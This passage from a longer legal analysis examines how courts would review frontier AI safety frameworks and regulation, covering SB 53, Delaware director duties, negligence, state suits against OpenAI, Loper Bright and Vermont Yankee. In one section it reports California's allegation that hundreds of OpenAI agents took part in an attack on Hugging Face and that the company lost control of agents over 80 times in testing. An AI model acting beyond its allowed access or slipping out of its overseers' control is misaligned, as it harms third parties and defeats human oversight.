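A developer can avoid a breach by changing its framework before it acts. SB 53 requires a company that makes a "material modification" to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the Act sets no standard for the justification. An agency that reverses its policy, by contrast, has to give reasons that a court can review.

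The 30-day period also leaves a gap. Suppose a developer weakened its framework on Monday, released a model on Tuesday and published the change three weeks later. The company would say it had complied with the framework in force on Tuesday. The Attorney General could reply that the Act binds developers to the framework they have published, so the old version applied until the new one appeared. The Attorney General's reading fits a transparency law better, but the text doesn't settle the point. The Codex dispute suggests a subtler version of the problem. A company that clarifies its framework in a model's safety report may in effect have modified it, but the Attorney General would have to show that the clarification was a material change.

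A developer can also write the flexibility into the framework. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That revision came before SB 53 took effect, but a company using such a clause today could argue that it was applying its framework rather than modifying it, and that the 30-day rule therefore didn't cover the change. A court could then check whether the company had met its own conditions.

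This gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague. A company that promises specific tests and firm thresholds, which the state can enforce, takes on much more legal risk than one that promises to use good judgement. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" may counteract this a little, because it would let a court reject a framework as too vague, but not as too lenient.

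### What shareholders can ask a court to examine

Company law protects the company and its shareholders. Members of the public who might be harmed have no claim of their own under it. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, including the OpenAI and Anthropic companies that develop their models. Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision served the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts the presumption, the court won't reconsider the decision.

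The business judgment rule comes close to pure procedural review. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge wrote that directors are not liable because a court later thinks their decision was wrong, even "stupid" or "egregious", if they used a rational process or acted in good faith. Uninformed decisions get less protection. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent after they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, following a 20-minute presentation. Delaware then let companies shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, so shareholders seeking damages from directors now usually have to show disloyalty or bad faith.

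A board that studied the test results, listened to its safety staff's objections and released a dangerous model anyway would probably win if its shareholders sued. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware's statute treats this duty as met if the decision was informed, disinterested and not one that every person of sound judgement would reject. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they must generally together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

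*Caremark* also created a duty of oversight, which has proved more useful in safety cases. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious legal risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Courts long described such claims as among the hardest to win. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it, although managers had received repeated reports of contamination. Complying with food regulations, as the company said it had, didn't show that the directors themselves had tried to oversee safety.

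A Delaware judge applied *Marchand* to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to investigate properly after the first crash. The judge refused to dismiss the case, and the directors later settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Neither *Marchand* nor *Boeing* was a final judgment that directors had broken the law, but both show that a board can't leave the main danger of its business entirely to management.

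A frontier developer whose board never received the results of dangerous-capability tests would be in a similar position. A board that received regular reports but made poor decisions about them would be much harder to sue. Delaware judges have also resisted applying *Caremark* to ordinary business risks. In 2009 one dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have foreseen its losses on subprime mortgages, reasoning that evaluating business risk is the directors' job. The directors of an AI company might make the same argument about a danger that no law required them to control.

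SB 53 weakens that reply by making it a legal duty to follow the framework, so directors who ignore repeated breaches are ignoring violations of law. They also can't accept a $1 million penalty as the price of an early release, because the business judgment rule doesn't protect a decision to break the law for profit. The statute may affect a developer's directors more through company law than through its own modest fines.

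### Negligence and industry custom

In a negligence case, a court or jury judges the conduct itself. The plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm of a kind the law compensates. A careful process helps the company's defense, but a jury may still find that no reasonable developer would have released the system.

Following industry practice is not a complete defence. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugboats that lost their coal barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed the forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners responsible because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He reasoned that a radio was cheap compared with the loss it could prevent.

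Hand later wrote the comparison as a formula in which a precaution is required if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. For a frontier model L might be enormous, but nobody can estimate P with much confidence. The formula works better for judging a specific precaution, such as closing a known hole in a testing environment, than for deciding whether to release a model at all.

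Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use the tugboat case in *Catastrophic Liability* to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, since courts can use them to decide what reasonable practice is. A published standard is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may decide that it requires too little or too much, so "legal force" is a little strong. A developer's own framework would also be evidence. Breaking it isn't automatically negligent, but it can show that the company knew of a danger and thought the precaution practical. If the company had recently weakened the framework, the plaintiff could show the jury the old version.

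Compliance with SB 53 would not usually settle a negligence case either. The Act states that its duties add to those under other laws and don't limit existing remedies. A plaintiff could also argue that a breach of SB 53 is evidence of negligence, but would have to persuade the court that the statute was meant to prevent the kind of injury the plaintiff suffered.

Negligence law also has gaps. A claim normally requires actual harm, so it comes too late to stop a first catastrophe. A victim might struggle to show that a criminal succeeded because of a model's help, and New York's statute preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible. Courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents out of the neighbourhood, because the leak had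 not injured the businesses or damaged their property. Companies that lost income during a cyberattack by an AI agent could face the same objection.

### How states have pleaded their cases against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) lists ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Negligence concerns how careful the company was, strict liability concerns whether the product was defective regardless of that care, and misrepresentation concerns what the company told the public. According to Fortune, Florida's Attorney General said that OpenAI and Altman had "ignored internal and external safety warnings". Proving this would help with most of the counts, because it would show what the company knew.

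California's suit of 16 November is closer to a dispute over a safety framework, because it concerns how OpenAI tested experimental models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI disputes the state's account. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, the company replied that it had published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

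The complaint combines two criticisms that SB 53 would separate. California alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment, which is a claim that the safeguards were inadequate regardless of what the policies required. Under unfair competition law, the state can challenge misleading assurances and other unlawful or unfair practices. In a public nuisance claim, the court asks whether the defendant has unreasonably interfered with a public right, and it can weigh the harm against the usefulness of the activity. A judge who reached that question would assess OpenAI's safety decisions directly.

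The state also wants an injunction, an order controlling future conduct, so the court would have to do more than decide whether OpenAI behaved badly in July. It might have to specify how isolated a testing environment must be or how closely staff must watch it, and then supervise compliance. Judges do this in other industries, often with a technical monitor, but courts normally leave such detailed engineering choices to an agency when there is one.

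Private groups are trying a similar route. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California court. They rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Private plaintiffs have standing under this law only if they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet that test by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, as long as it wasn't merely preparing a lawsuit. This is easier to satisfy than the federal rule under which the doctors' groups lost the abortion drug case, so a safety group is more likely to be heard against a developer in California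 than against an agency in federal court.

| Route | Who sues | What the court examines | Deference to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The state's Attorney General | Whether the company published and followed a framework and described the risks honestly | High on the framework's content, little on whether the company followed it |
| Business judgment rule | Shareholders | Whether directors were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith | Very high on the decision itself |
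| *Caremark* oversight | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Whether the board tried to monitor safety and responded to warnings | High; the plaintiff must show bad faith |
| Negligence | Injured people, and sometimes a state | Whether the company took reasonable care | Little; custom and frameworks are only evidence |
| Unfair competition and public nuisance | A state, and some private plaintiffs | Whether the company misled people or unreasonably endangered the public | Little, though a judge may hesitate to dictate technical safeguards |

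## Deciding what the statute lets the regulator do

Unlike a developer, which may release a model unless a law forbids it, a regulator needs legal authority to act. So once a court has a government decision it can review, it must decide what the regulator's statute authorizes. American judges now defer to regulators less on this question than on any other.

### From *Chevron* to *Loper Bright*

*Chevron* (1984) concerned the Clean Air Act, which regulated each "stationary source" of air pollution. The EPA let states treat all the equipment in a plant as one source. The Supreme Court upheld this reading using a two-step test. If Congress had addressed the precise question, judges enforced its answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they accepted any permissible reading by the agency, even one they would not have chosen. The Court later justified the test by presuming that when Congress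 left an ambiguity, it wanted the agency to resolve it.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three in *Loper Bright*, a case brought by fishing companies that objected to paying for the observers they had to carry at sea. It sent the dispute about observers back to the lower courts. Chief Justice Roberts relied on section 706, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that many ambiguities are unintentional, so they don't show that Congress wanted an agency to resolve them, even in a technical statute. Past rulings that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remained binding.

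An agency's view can still persuade a judge. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), its weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent. Roberts added that an interpretation the agency adopted when the statute was new, and has kept since, may be especially useful. An AI regulator would therefore do better to publish a careful interpretation soon after Congress acts than to wait until a developer sues.

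Congress can also give an agency discretion, within limits that the court enforces. It can use flexible words such as "reasonable", let the agency define a term, or let it fill in the details of a scheme. One of Roberts's examples is a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a term the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines by regulation.

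### Three ways to define a regulated model

If Congress required licences for frontier models, its definition of the models covered would largely determine which decisions fell to judges and which to the regulator.

| Wording of the statute | What the court decides | What it leaves to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | What counts as training, and as one model | Finding how many operations a developer used |
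| The same, but the regulator may update the definition | Which parts the regulator may change, and for what purpose | Choosing the new threshold, with adequate reasons |
| Any model that poses an "unreasonable risk" | Which harms count, and whether costs and benefits matter | Judging whether a particular model's risk is unreasonable |

A fixed number leaves the regulator the least discretion, though it doesn't remove every legal dispute. For example, a developer might train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, a technique called distillation. If the statute doesn't specify whether the larger model's operations count toward the number, a judge must decide, and under *Skidmore* the judge gives the regulator's answer only as much weight as its persuasiveness warrants.

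Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, compares several definitions in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* and warns that better algorithms let developers build highly capable models with less computation. If a dangerous model fell below the threshold, the regulator could not require a licence for it, even if its test results were alarming, because a regulation generally can't override a statutory definition.

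An updating power avoids that problem only as far as its wording allows. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027. But the bill also limited its main category to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not have changed that figure as computing became cheaper. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) was more flexible. It set a temporary threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and told the Commerce Department to replace it with a "set of technical conditions" and keep them current. If Congress copied the California wording, a court would probably strike down a rule that replaced computation with scores on a hacking test, but wording like that of Biden's order would probably allow it.

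"Unreasonable risk" would give the regulator the most discretion, but courts have found legal limits in similarly broad language. The *Benzene* case (1980) concerned a Labor Department rule that cut the permitted workplace exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. The leading opinion held that the department first had to find a significant risk at the old level, because a "safe" workplace need not be free of all risk. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not decide that regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary" without considering cost.

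A judge might require an AI regulator to weigh a model's benefits, or to consider whether the model adds any danger when a rival's model already offers the same help. Within those limits, the regulator would decide how much risk is too much, and courts would defer heavily to its assessment of the scientific evidence.

Some disputes are about whether a statutory term applies to particular facts. In 1944 the Supreme Court deferred to the labour board's finding that newsboys were "employees", but Roberts acknowledged in *Loper Bright* that the Court had been inconsistent in such cases. A regulator that found that a particular model posed an "unreasonable risk" could not be sure that a court would defer to it.

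Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by listing the harms that matter and expressly letting the regulator define covered models by rule. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 that would impose reporting duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue test is simpler to apply, but it could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

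### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect Congress to say so clearly when it gives an agency a power of vast economic and political significance. They are more suspicious when the agency has never claimed the power before. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the EPA force a national shift away from coal. The Court also refused to read a workplace safety statute as authorizing a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans, or a power to "waive or modify" loan rules as allowing the government to cancel $430 billion of student debt.

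President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a President "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), six Supreme Court justices held that this power doesn't include tariffs, but they disagreed about how much the major questions doctrine adds. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it, while Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. All six agreed that tariffs are taxes, that none of the statute's nine verbs covers raising revenue, and that Congress uses explicit words and sets limits when it delegates tariff powers.

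Ronald Levin, a law professor, suggests in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine may now matter less. Nothing in Roberts's opinion indicates that he would have decided the case differently without it, and Barrett now describes her version as ordinary interpretation. Even if Levin is right, an improvised AI licensing scheme wouldn't be much easier to defend. A developer could argue that such a large power needs clear authorisation, and also that the statute's words don't reach that far on any normal reading.

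The government would answer that AI controls concern national security. In 2025 Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine in that field, where Congress usually means to give the President flexibility. The three justices who relied on the doctrine in the tariff case rejected an exception for emergency statutes. They also rejected one for tariffs that affect foreign affairs, but mainly because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. They left open how the doctrine applies to other foreign affairs powers, which could include controls on AI exports.

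### Whether Congress may delegate the choice at all

Even a clear grant of power must satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its power to legislate. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test is lenient. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

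The case behind that comment, the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Telecommunications companies must contribute whatever is "sufficient" to support the fund, and the commission sets the amount. The challengers wanted Congress to fix a rate or a cap. The Court held, six to three, that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, because the statute identifies whom the fund should help and limits the fund to essential, affordable and widely used services. Congress had described those services as "evolving", but the Court allowed the commission to update which services qualify under fixed criteria.

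This reasoning would support an AI statute that lets the regulator update its definition of the models covered. Congress could safely delegate this power if it named the dangers it wanted to control and told the regulator what to consider when changing the threshold. An instruction to prevent "unreasonable risk" would probably survive too, especially if the statute listed the relevant harms. A bare instruction to regulate AI would be more vulnerable, since the Court expects more guidance when a power affects the whole economy.

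An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the Court is losing interest in strengthening the nondelegation doctrine because the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* already address the concerns behind it. Kavanaugh made a similar point in his 2025 opinion. A developer would therefore usually do better to argue that the regulator misread its statute than that Congress had no power to pass it.

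### Licensing under existing statutes

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* concludes that the federal government would almost certainly need new legislation to create a robust licensing regime for frontier models. It identifies export controls and the Defense Production Act as two of the more promising existing powers for creating parts of such a regime without waiting for Congress.

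Export-control law offers the government its best argument because it already includes licensing. In the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, the Commerce Department relied on a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework "facially plausible" and thought it most clearly fit model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that sends weights abroad transfers the technology itself.

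Remote use of a model is much harder to describe as an export, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote access to software as outside its rules. The Harvard Law Review essay on the directive adds that, under a 2016 rule, potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The department could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by querying it at scale, but the essay notes that the export rules exclude a program's machine-readable code from the relevant definition, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

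The advisory opinions would weaken the department's case for deference under *Skidmore*, because its new position contradicts a long-standing one. Courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations (*Auer* deference), but in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the Supreme Court limited this to genuinely ambiguous rules and warned against readings that unfairly surprise the people affected. Anthropic had little reason to expect the department to abandon advice that was still on its website.

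Mayer Brown also cites a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, as a sign that the department lacks the power to control remote access now, since the bill would expressly grant it. This is weaker evidence, because legislators sometimes propose to confirm a power that an agency already has. No court resolved the issue before the department lifted the directive. Because export decisions are exempt from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, a future challenger might have to show more than that the department failed to adopt the best reading of the statute.

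Even if the department won on remote access, export law would not let it require a license for a model's release to Americans. The June directive had that effect only because Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality. IEEPA lets a President prohibit certain transactions as well as regulate them, so a ban on foreign access would fit its words better than a tariff did. But IEEPA has a similar limit, because the threat must come mainly from abroad and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The statute also protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

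The Defense Production Act applies directly to domestic companies. It lets the President prioritise defence contracts, allocate materials, services and facilities, and collect information about industry. Biden relied on it in an executive order that required developers to report on powerful models. The Mercatus Center, a research group that favours free markets, argues that parts of the order went beyond the Act, which earlier Presidents had used for tangible problems of supply and production.

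Reporting is easier to defend than licensing, because the Act expressly provides for gathering information. To defend licensing, the government could argue that the power to allocate facilities lets it reserve large data centres for developers whose models pass safety tests. The Act gives the President wide discretion over allocation, but it restricts his control of the civilian market for materials unless they are scarce and essential to defence. The government would also be using a power to secure supplies to impose a permanent safety test on commercial products, which is the kind of new and sweeping claim that troubled the Court in the tariff case.

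Existing law could probably support licences for exporting model weights and some compulsory reporting, but not a general requirement to get a licence before releasing models in the United States. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a proper framework if the government is going to switch models on and off. He notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block models found in outside assessments to pose "unacceptable risks". A statute expressly granting that power would largely answer the major questions objection, though lawyers would then argue about which risks are "unacceptable".

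### Lower courts since *Loper Bright*

*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) examines how courts cited the ruling in its first six months, from 28 June to 27 December 2024. More than 400 decisions did so. Craig reviewed all 10 from the Supreme Court, all 111 from federal appeals courts and all 28 from state courts. She also reviewed 121 federal trial court decisions that engaged seriously with the ruling, and left out roughly 150 that mostly just mentioned it.

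Federal courts in her sample invalidated almost 84% of new agency rules but upheld more than 60% of other agency actions, including orders in individual cases. If that pattern held for AI, a regulator would be more likely to lose in court over a rule defining "frontier model" than over a decision to refuse a licence for one model.

The 84% figure doesn't measure the effect of *Loper Bright*, though. Craig thinks many of the rules would have failed anyway. Her sample contains only decisions that cited the case, so it leaves out challenges that judges resolved on other grounds. Several courts considered the same rule on sex discrimination in education, so the decisions aren't all independent. The study also covers only the last months of the Biden administration, when the courts were reviewing a particular set of contested rules.

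Craig found that lower courts already disagreed about how *Loper Bright* affects *Skidmore* and *Auer* deference. State courts also responded differently to the ruling, because it interprets a federal statute and does not control how they review state agencies. Hawaii's supreme court condemned the ruling, while courts in states that had already abandoned deference tended to approve of it. A California judge reading SB 53 would therefore follow California's own rules on deference.

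*A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) examines how the Supreme Court used *Loper Bright* in the term after the ruling. Mulvey helped represent the fishing companies in that case, and even he and Pepson consider many questions unresolved, including whether "independent judgment" requires a court to consider a legal issue entirely afresh.

### How much power moved to judges

In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Kagan objected that the majority had given itself "exclusive power over every open issue" of regulatory law, however technical. She thought, for example, that Congress would rather have the Food and Drug Administration than a judge decide whether a particular chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a statute on medicines. An AI statute could easily raise similar questions, such as whether several networks working together are one "model" or whether a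 system acts "autonomously".

Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, thinks the ruling will change much less than Kagan feared. He reads it mainly as a statement of principle that courts have the last word on law. Judges can still give weight to an agency's expertise through *Skidmore*, or by finding that Congress delegated a choice to the agency. Judges have no more technical knowledge than before, and many disputes still mix law with facts that the agency understands better. The Court's deference to the agency in the 2025 railway case supports his view.

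Wildermuth (2026) takes a position between the two in *The Brave New World of Administrative Law*. She sees a real transfer of power from agencies to the courts, the President and, to a lesser extent, Congress. But she thinks most justices want to return to something like the system of 1946, when Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, rather than dismantle the regulatory state.

For frontier AI, Desai's reading fits a statute that expressly leaves technical choices to the regulator, since judges would mostly review how it made them. Kagan's concern would be justified if Congress used technical terms without defining them or letting the regulator define them. Judges would then have to define the terms themselves, and the regulator couldn't replace their definition as the technology changed.

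## Checking the steps the regulator had to follow

A regulator with clear authority can still lose in court if it skipped a step the law required. Judges decide for themselves whether it did. But they can enforce only steps that come from a statute, the Constitution or the agency's own regulations, and these often require less than a challenger would like. The required steps depend largely on whether the agency is making a rule for all developers or deciding one developer's case.

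### Notice and comment

If the regulator wants to set a testing standard for every frontier model, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to publish its proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and let anyone interested comment in writing. It must then publish the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The Act doesn't normally require a hearing.

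The agency may change its proposal after reading the comments, within limits. Under the "logical outgrowth" test, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, a final rule can't differ so much from the proposal that the people affected had no real chance to comment on it. In *BASF Wyandotte Corp. v. Costle* (1979), pesticide makers raised this objection after the EPA revised its interim limits on water pollution. The 1st Circuit rejected it, reasoning that procedural rules exist to let the public participate and not "to be a straitjacket for agencies". A regulator that proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations could therefore probably settle on 10²⁵ if its notice had invited comments on the level. The final rule would be harder to defend if it replaced the computing threshold with a biology test that the notice never mentioned.

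Some rules are exempt, including interpretive rules, general statements of policy, and rules about government contracts, military functions, or foreign affairs. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of possible AI licensing, think AI rules could fall within the military or foreign affairs exemption. This seems plausible for a rule about the armed forces' own models. But courts read the exemption narrowly, and licensing a commercial product doesn't become a military function just because the product could be dangerous.

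An agency can also skip notice and comment for "good cause", if the process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), a federal appeals court accepted this justification for rules that let the government revoke the certificates of pilots it considered security risks. The agencies had issued the rules in 2003, more than a year after the September 11 attacks. The same court rejected the EPA's claim of good cause in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012). The EPA had hurriedly let one manufacturer keep selling diesel engines that exceeded a pollution limit, as long as it paid a penalty, and the only urgent problem was that manufacturer's own commercial trouble.

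An AI regulator would have a good argument for skipping consultation if it had just discovered that several models could be made to reveal the same dangerous information. The general speed of AI progress would be a poor argument on its own, because it would excuse the regulator from consulting on any decision.

### Disclosing the technical data

Comments on a proposed rule are of little use if the agency withholds the evidence behind it. In 1973 a federal appeals court sent back the EPA's emission standard for new cement plants. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the agency had given manufacturers its test results and methods too late for them to comment, and had not adequately answered their technical criticisms.

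Another appeals court applied the same principle in *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977). The Food and Drug Administration required processors to heat smoked fish enough to prevent botulism, and a whitefish company said the treatment would ruin its product. The court refused to enforce the rule against the company, partly because the agency had never disclosed the scientific studies it relied on.

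If an AI regulator based a danger threshold on its own tests, developers could use these cases to demand the scores, the method and the testing conditions, such as whether the testers had switched off a model's safeguards. Publishing the test questions could spoil the test or help an attacker, so the regulator would probably try to disclose a summary and some harmless examples instead. There is no settled rule on whether that would be enough.

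The principle itself can also be challenged. The Act lets an agency give notice by setting out its proposal or just describing the issues involved, and it doesn't mention data. In 2008 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote that *Portland Cement* was inconsistent with that text. His colleagues applied it anyway. Congress can remove the doubt by writing the duty into a statute, as it did for many rules under the Clean Air Act. In a 1982 case about copper smelters, summarised in Environmental Law Reporter (1982), the EPA had withheld economic forecasts until its rule was final. The court held that letting companies ask for reconsideration afterwards was no substitute for letting them comment first.

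### Individual decisions and the agency's own regulations

A decision to license or halt one model is an adjudication, so notice and comment doesn't apply. The Act requires a trial-like hearing only if another statute calls for a decision "on the record" after a hearing. Otherwise the agency must do little more than promptly notify the applicant of a refusal and briefly state its grounds. Before starting proceedings to withdraw a developer's existing licence, the agency must give written notice of the problem and a chance to fix it, unless the breach was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

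Congress can require more steps, as it did in the Atomic Energy Act, which entitles anyone whose interest a reactor licence may affect to request a hearing. According to the NRC, the early hearings closely resembled federal trials, and some lasted as long as seven years.

Agencies can also bind themselves through their own regulations. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a man facing deportation claimed that his name was on a list of "unsavory characters" the Attorney General wanted to deport, which had been sent to immigration officials. The Attorney General's own regulations required an appeals board to use its independent judgement in such cases. The Supreme Court held that he could not dictate the board's decision while those regulations were in force, and gave the man a chance to prove his claim. Under the *Accardi* rule, an AI regulator whose regulations required an outside evaluation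 before any refusal would have to obtain one, even if no statute required it.

The rule has limits. Courts often won't enforce internal manuals or guidance that the agency never meant to be binding. In 1970 the Supreme Court let an agency relax a filing rule designed mainly for its own convenience, because the change had not substantially harmed the people complaining. A regulator can also amend its regulations, but it must do so before departing from them.

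### *Vermont Yankee*

The leading case on adding procedures concerned nuclear waste. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission allowed the Vermont Yankee company to build a reactor in Vernon, Vermont. The company then applied for a licence to operate it, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected. When the hearing began in August 1971, officials refused to consider the effects of reprocessing the fuel or disposing of the waste.

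In late 1972 the commission decided to settle that issue for all reactors with a rule. It proposed either to ignore these effects as slight or to give them fixed numerical values, which officials would add to each reactor's costs and benefits. It published a staff survey of the fuel cycle and held a two-day hearing in February 1973. Participants could speak and submit documents, but they couldn't question witnesses or demand the agency's files. The commission adopted the fixed values in April 1974, and also granted Vermont Yankee its licence.

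The evidence on the most dangerous waste came almost entirely from a 20-page statement by Frank Pittman, the official in charge of the commission's waste programme. Some of the waste would need isolating for up to 250,000 years. Pittman described a surface store designed to last 100 years, and called the chance of a meltdown there "incredible". In 1976 a federal appeals court set aside the parts of the rule on waste and reprocessing. In his opinion, available on the legal website Justia, Chief Judge David Bazelon called Pittman's description of the store "vague, but glowing" and complained that nobody had been able to probe it. He listed procedures the commission might have used, including outside expert committees, limited cross-examination and money for the objectors' own research. He left the choice of procedure to the commission but required it to develop the facts fully.

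Bazelon defended this approach by arguing that judges, himself included, can't weigh highly technical evidence well, so they intrude less by improving the agency's procedures than by evaluating its science themselves.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed him. Rehnquist (1978), in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, held that the Act generally sets the most procedure that courts may demand in rulemaking. Agencies may offer more, but that is their choice. He gave three reasons:

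- If judges could demand whatever procedures seemed best, agencies could not predict what would survive, and would protect themselves by holding full trials every time.
- Judges would be criticising the choice of procedure with hindsight, using a record that didn't exist when the agency made the choice.
- More procedure doesn't necessarily produce a better record, and an informal rule need not rest on a hearing transcript at all.

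In the same opinion, the Court also reversed a ruling about two reactors in Michigan. The appeals court had said the commission should have sent a safety report back to its expert advisory committee for a clearer explanation. The justices thought that whether to do so was also for the commission to decide.

Rehnquist allowed exceptions for constitutional requirements, "extremely compelling circumstances" and perhaps a wholly unjustified break with long-standing practice. He also noted that due process might require more procedures when a rule singles out a very small number of people on individual grounds. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a developer might make that argument. It would have to show that the regulator was judging its particular conduct, since a general rule doesn't become an individual decision just because the industry has few companies.

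It is less clear whether Bazelon had done what the Court accused him of. He ended by calling the rule "capricious and arbitrary", which is a finding about the regulator's reasons, and Rehnquist conceded that the matter was "not entirely free from doubt". The Court sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the evidence supported the rule. Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) noted that lawyers disagreed widely about how much the decision would change.

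### Why a court can't order red-teaming

A safety group challenging a model's licence might argue that the regulator should have held a public hearing or ordered an outside evaluation or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Under *Vermont Yankee*, a court can't cancel the licence because the regulator skipped one of these steps, unless a law required that step. For the same reason, a developer that has been refused a licence can't demand an extra round of testing that no law requires. In 1990 the Supreme Court applied the same approach to informal individual decisions, when it reversed a ruling that a federal pensions agency should have given a steel company more chance to respond.

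A court can still find the evidence too thin. If the regulator licensed a model on the developer's assurance that its safeguards would hold, a judge might send the decision back because nothing in the record showed that anyone had tested the safeguards. The regulator could then choose how to fill the gap, such as by red-teaming the model or commissioning an outside study. Whether a court faults the evidence or the procedures affects how the regulator can respond, because a regulator told only that its evidence is thin might already have better evidence. Bazelon, however, cited a fellow judge's observation that the distinction often matters little.

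Anyone who wants compulsory outside evaluation should therefore ask Congress to require it in the statute and to specify when it must happen and who counts as independent. A general instruction to assess models carefully would let the regulator choose the method.

### Due process and an urgent order

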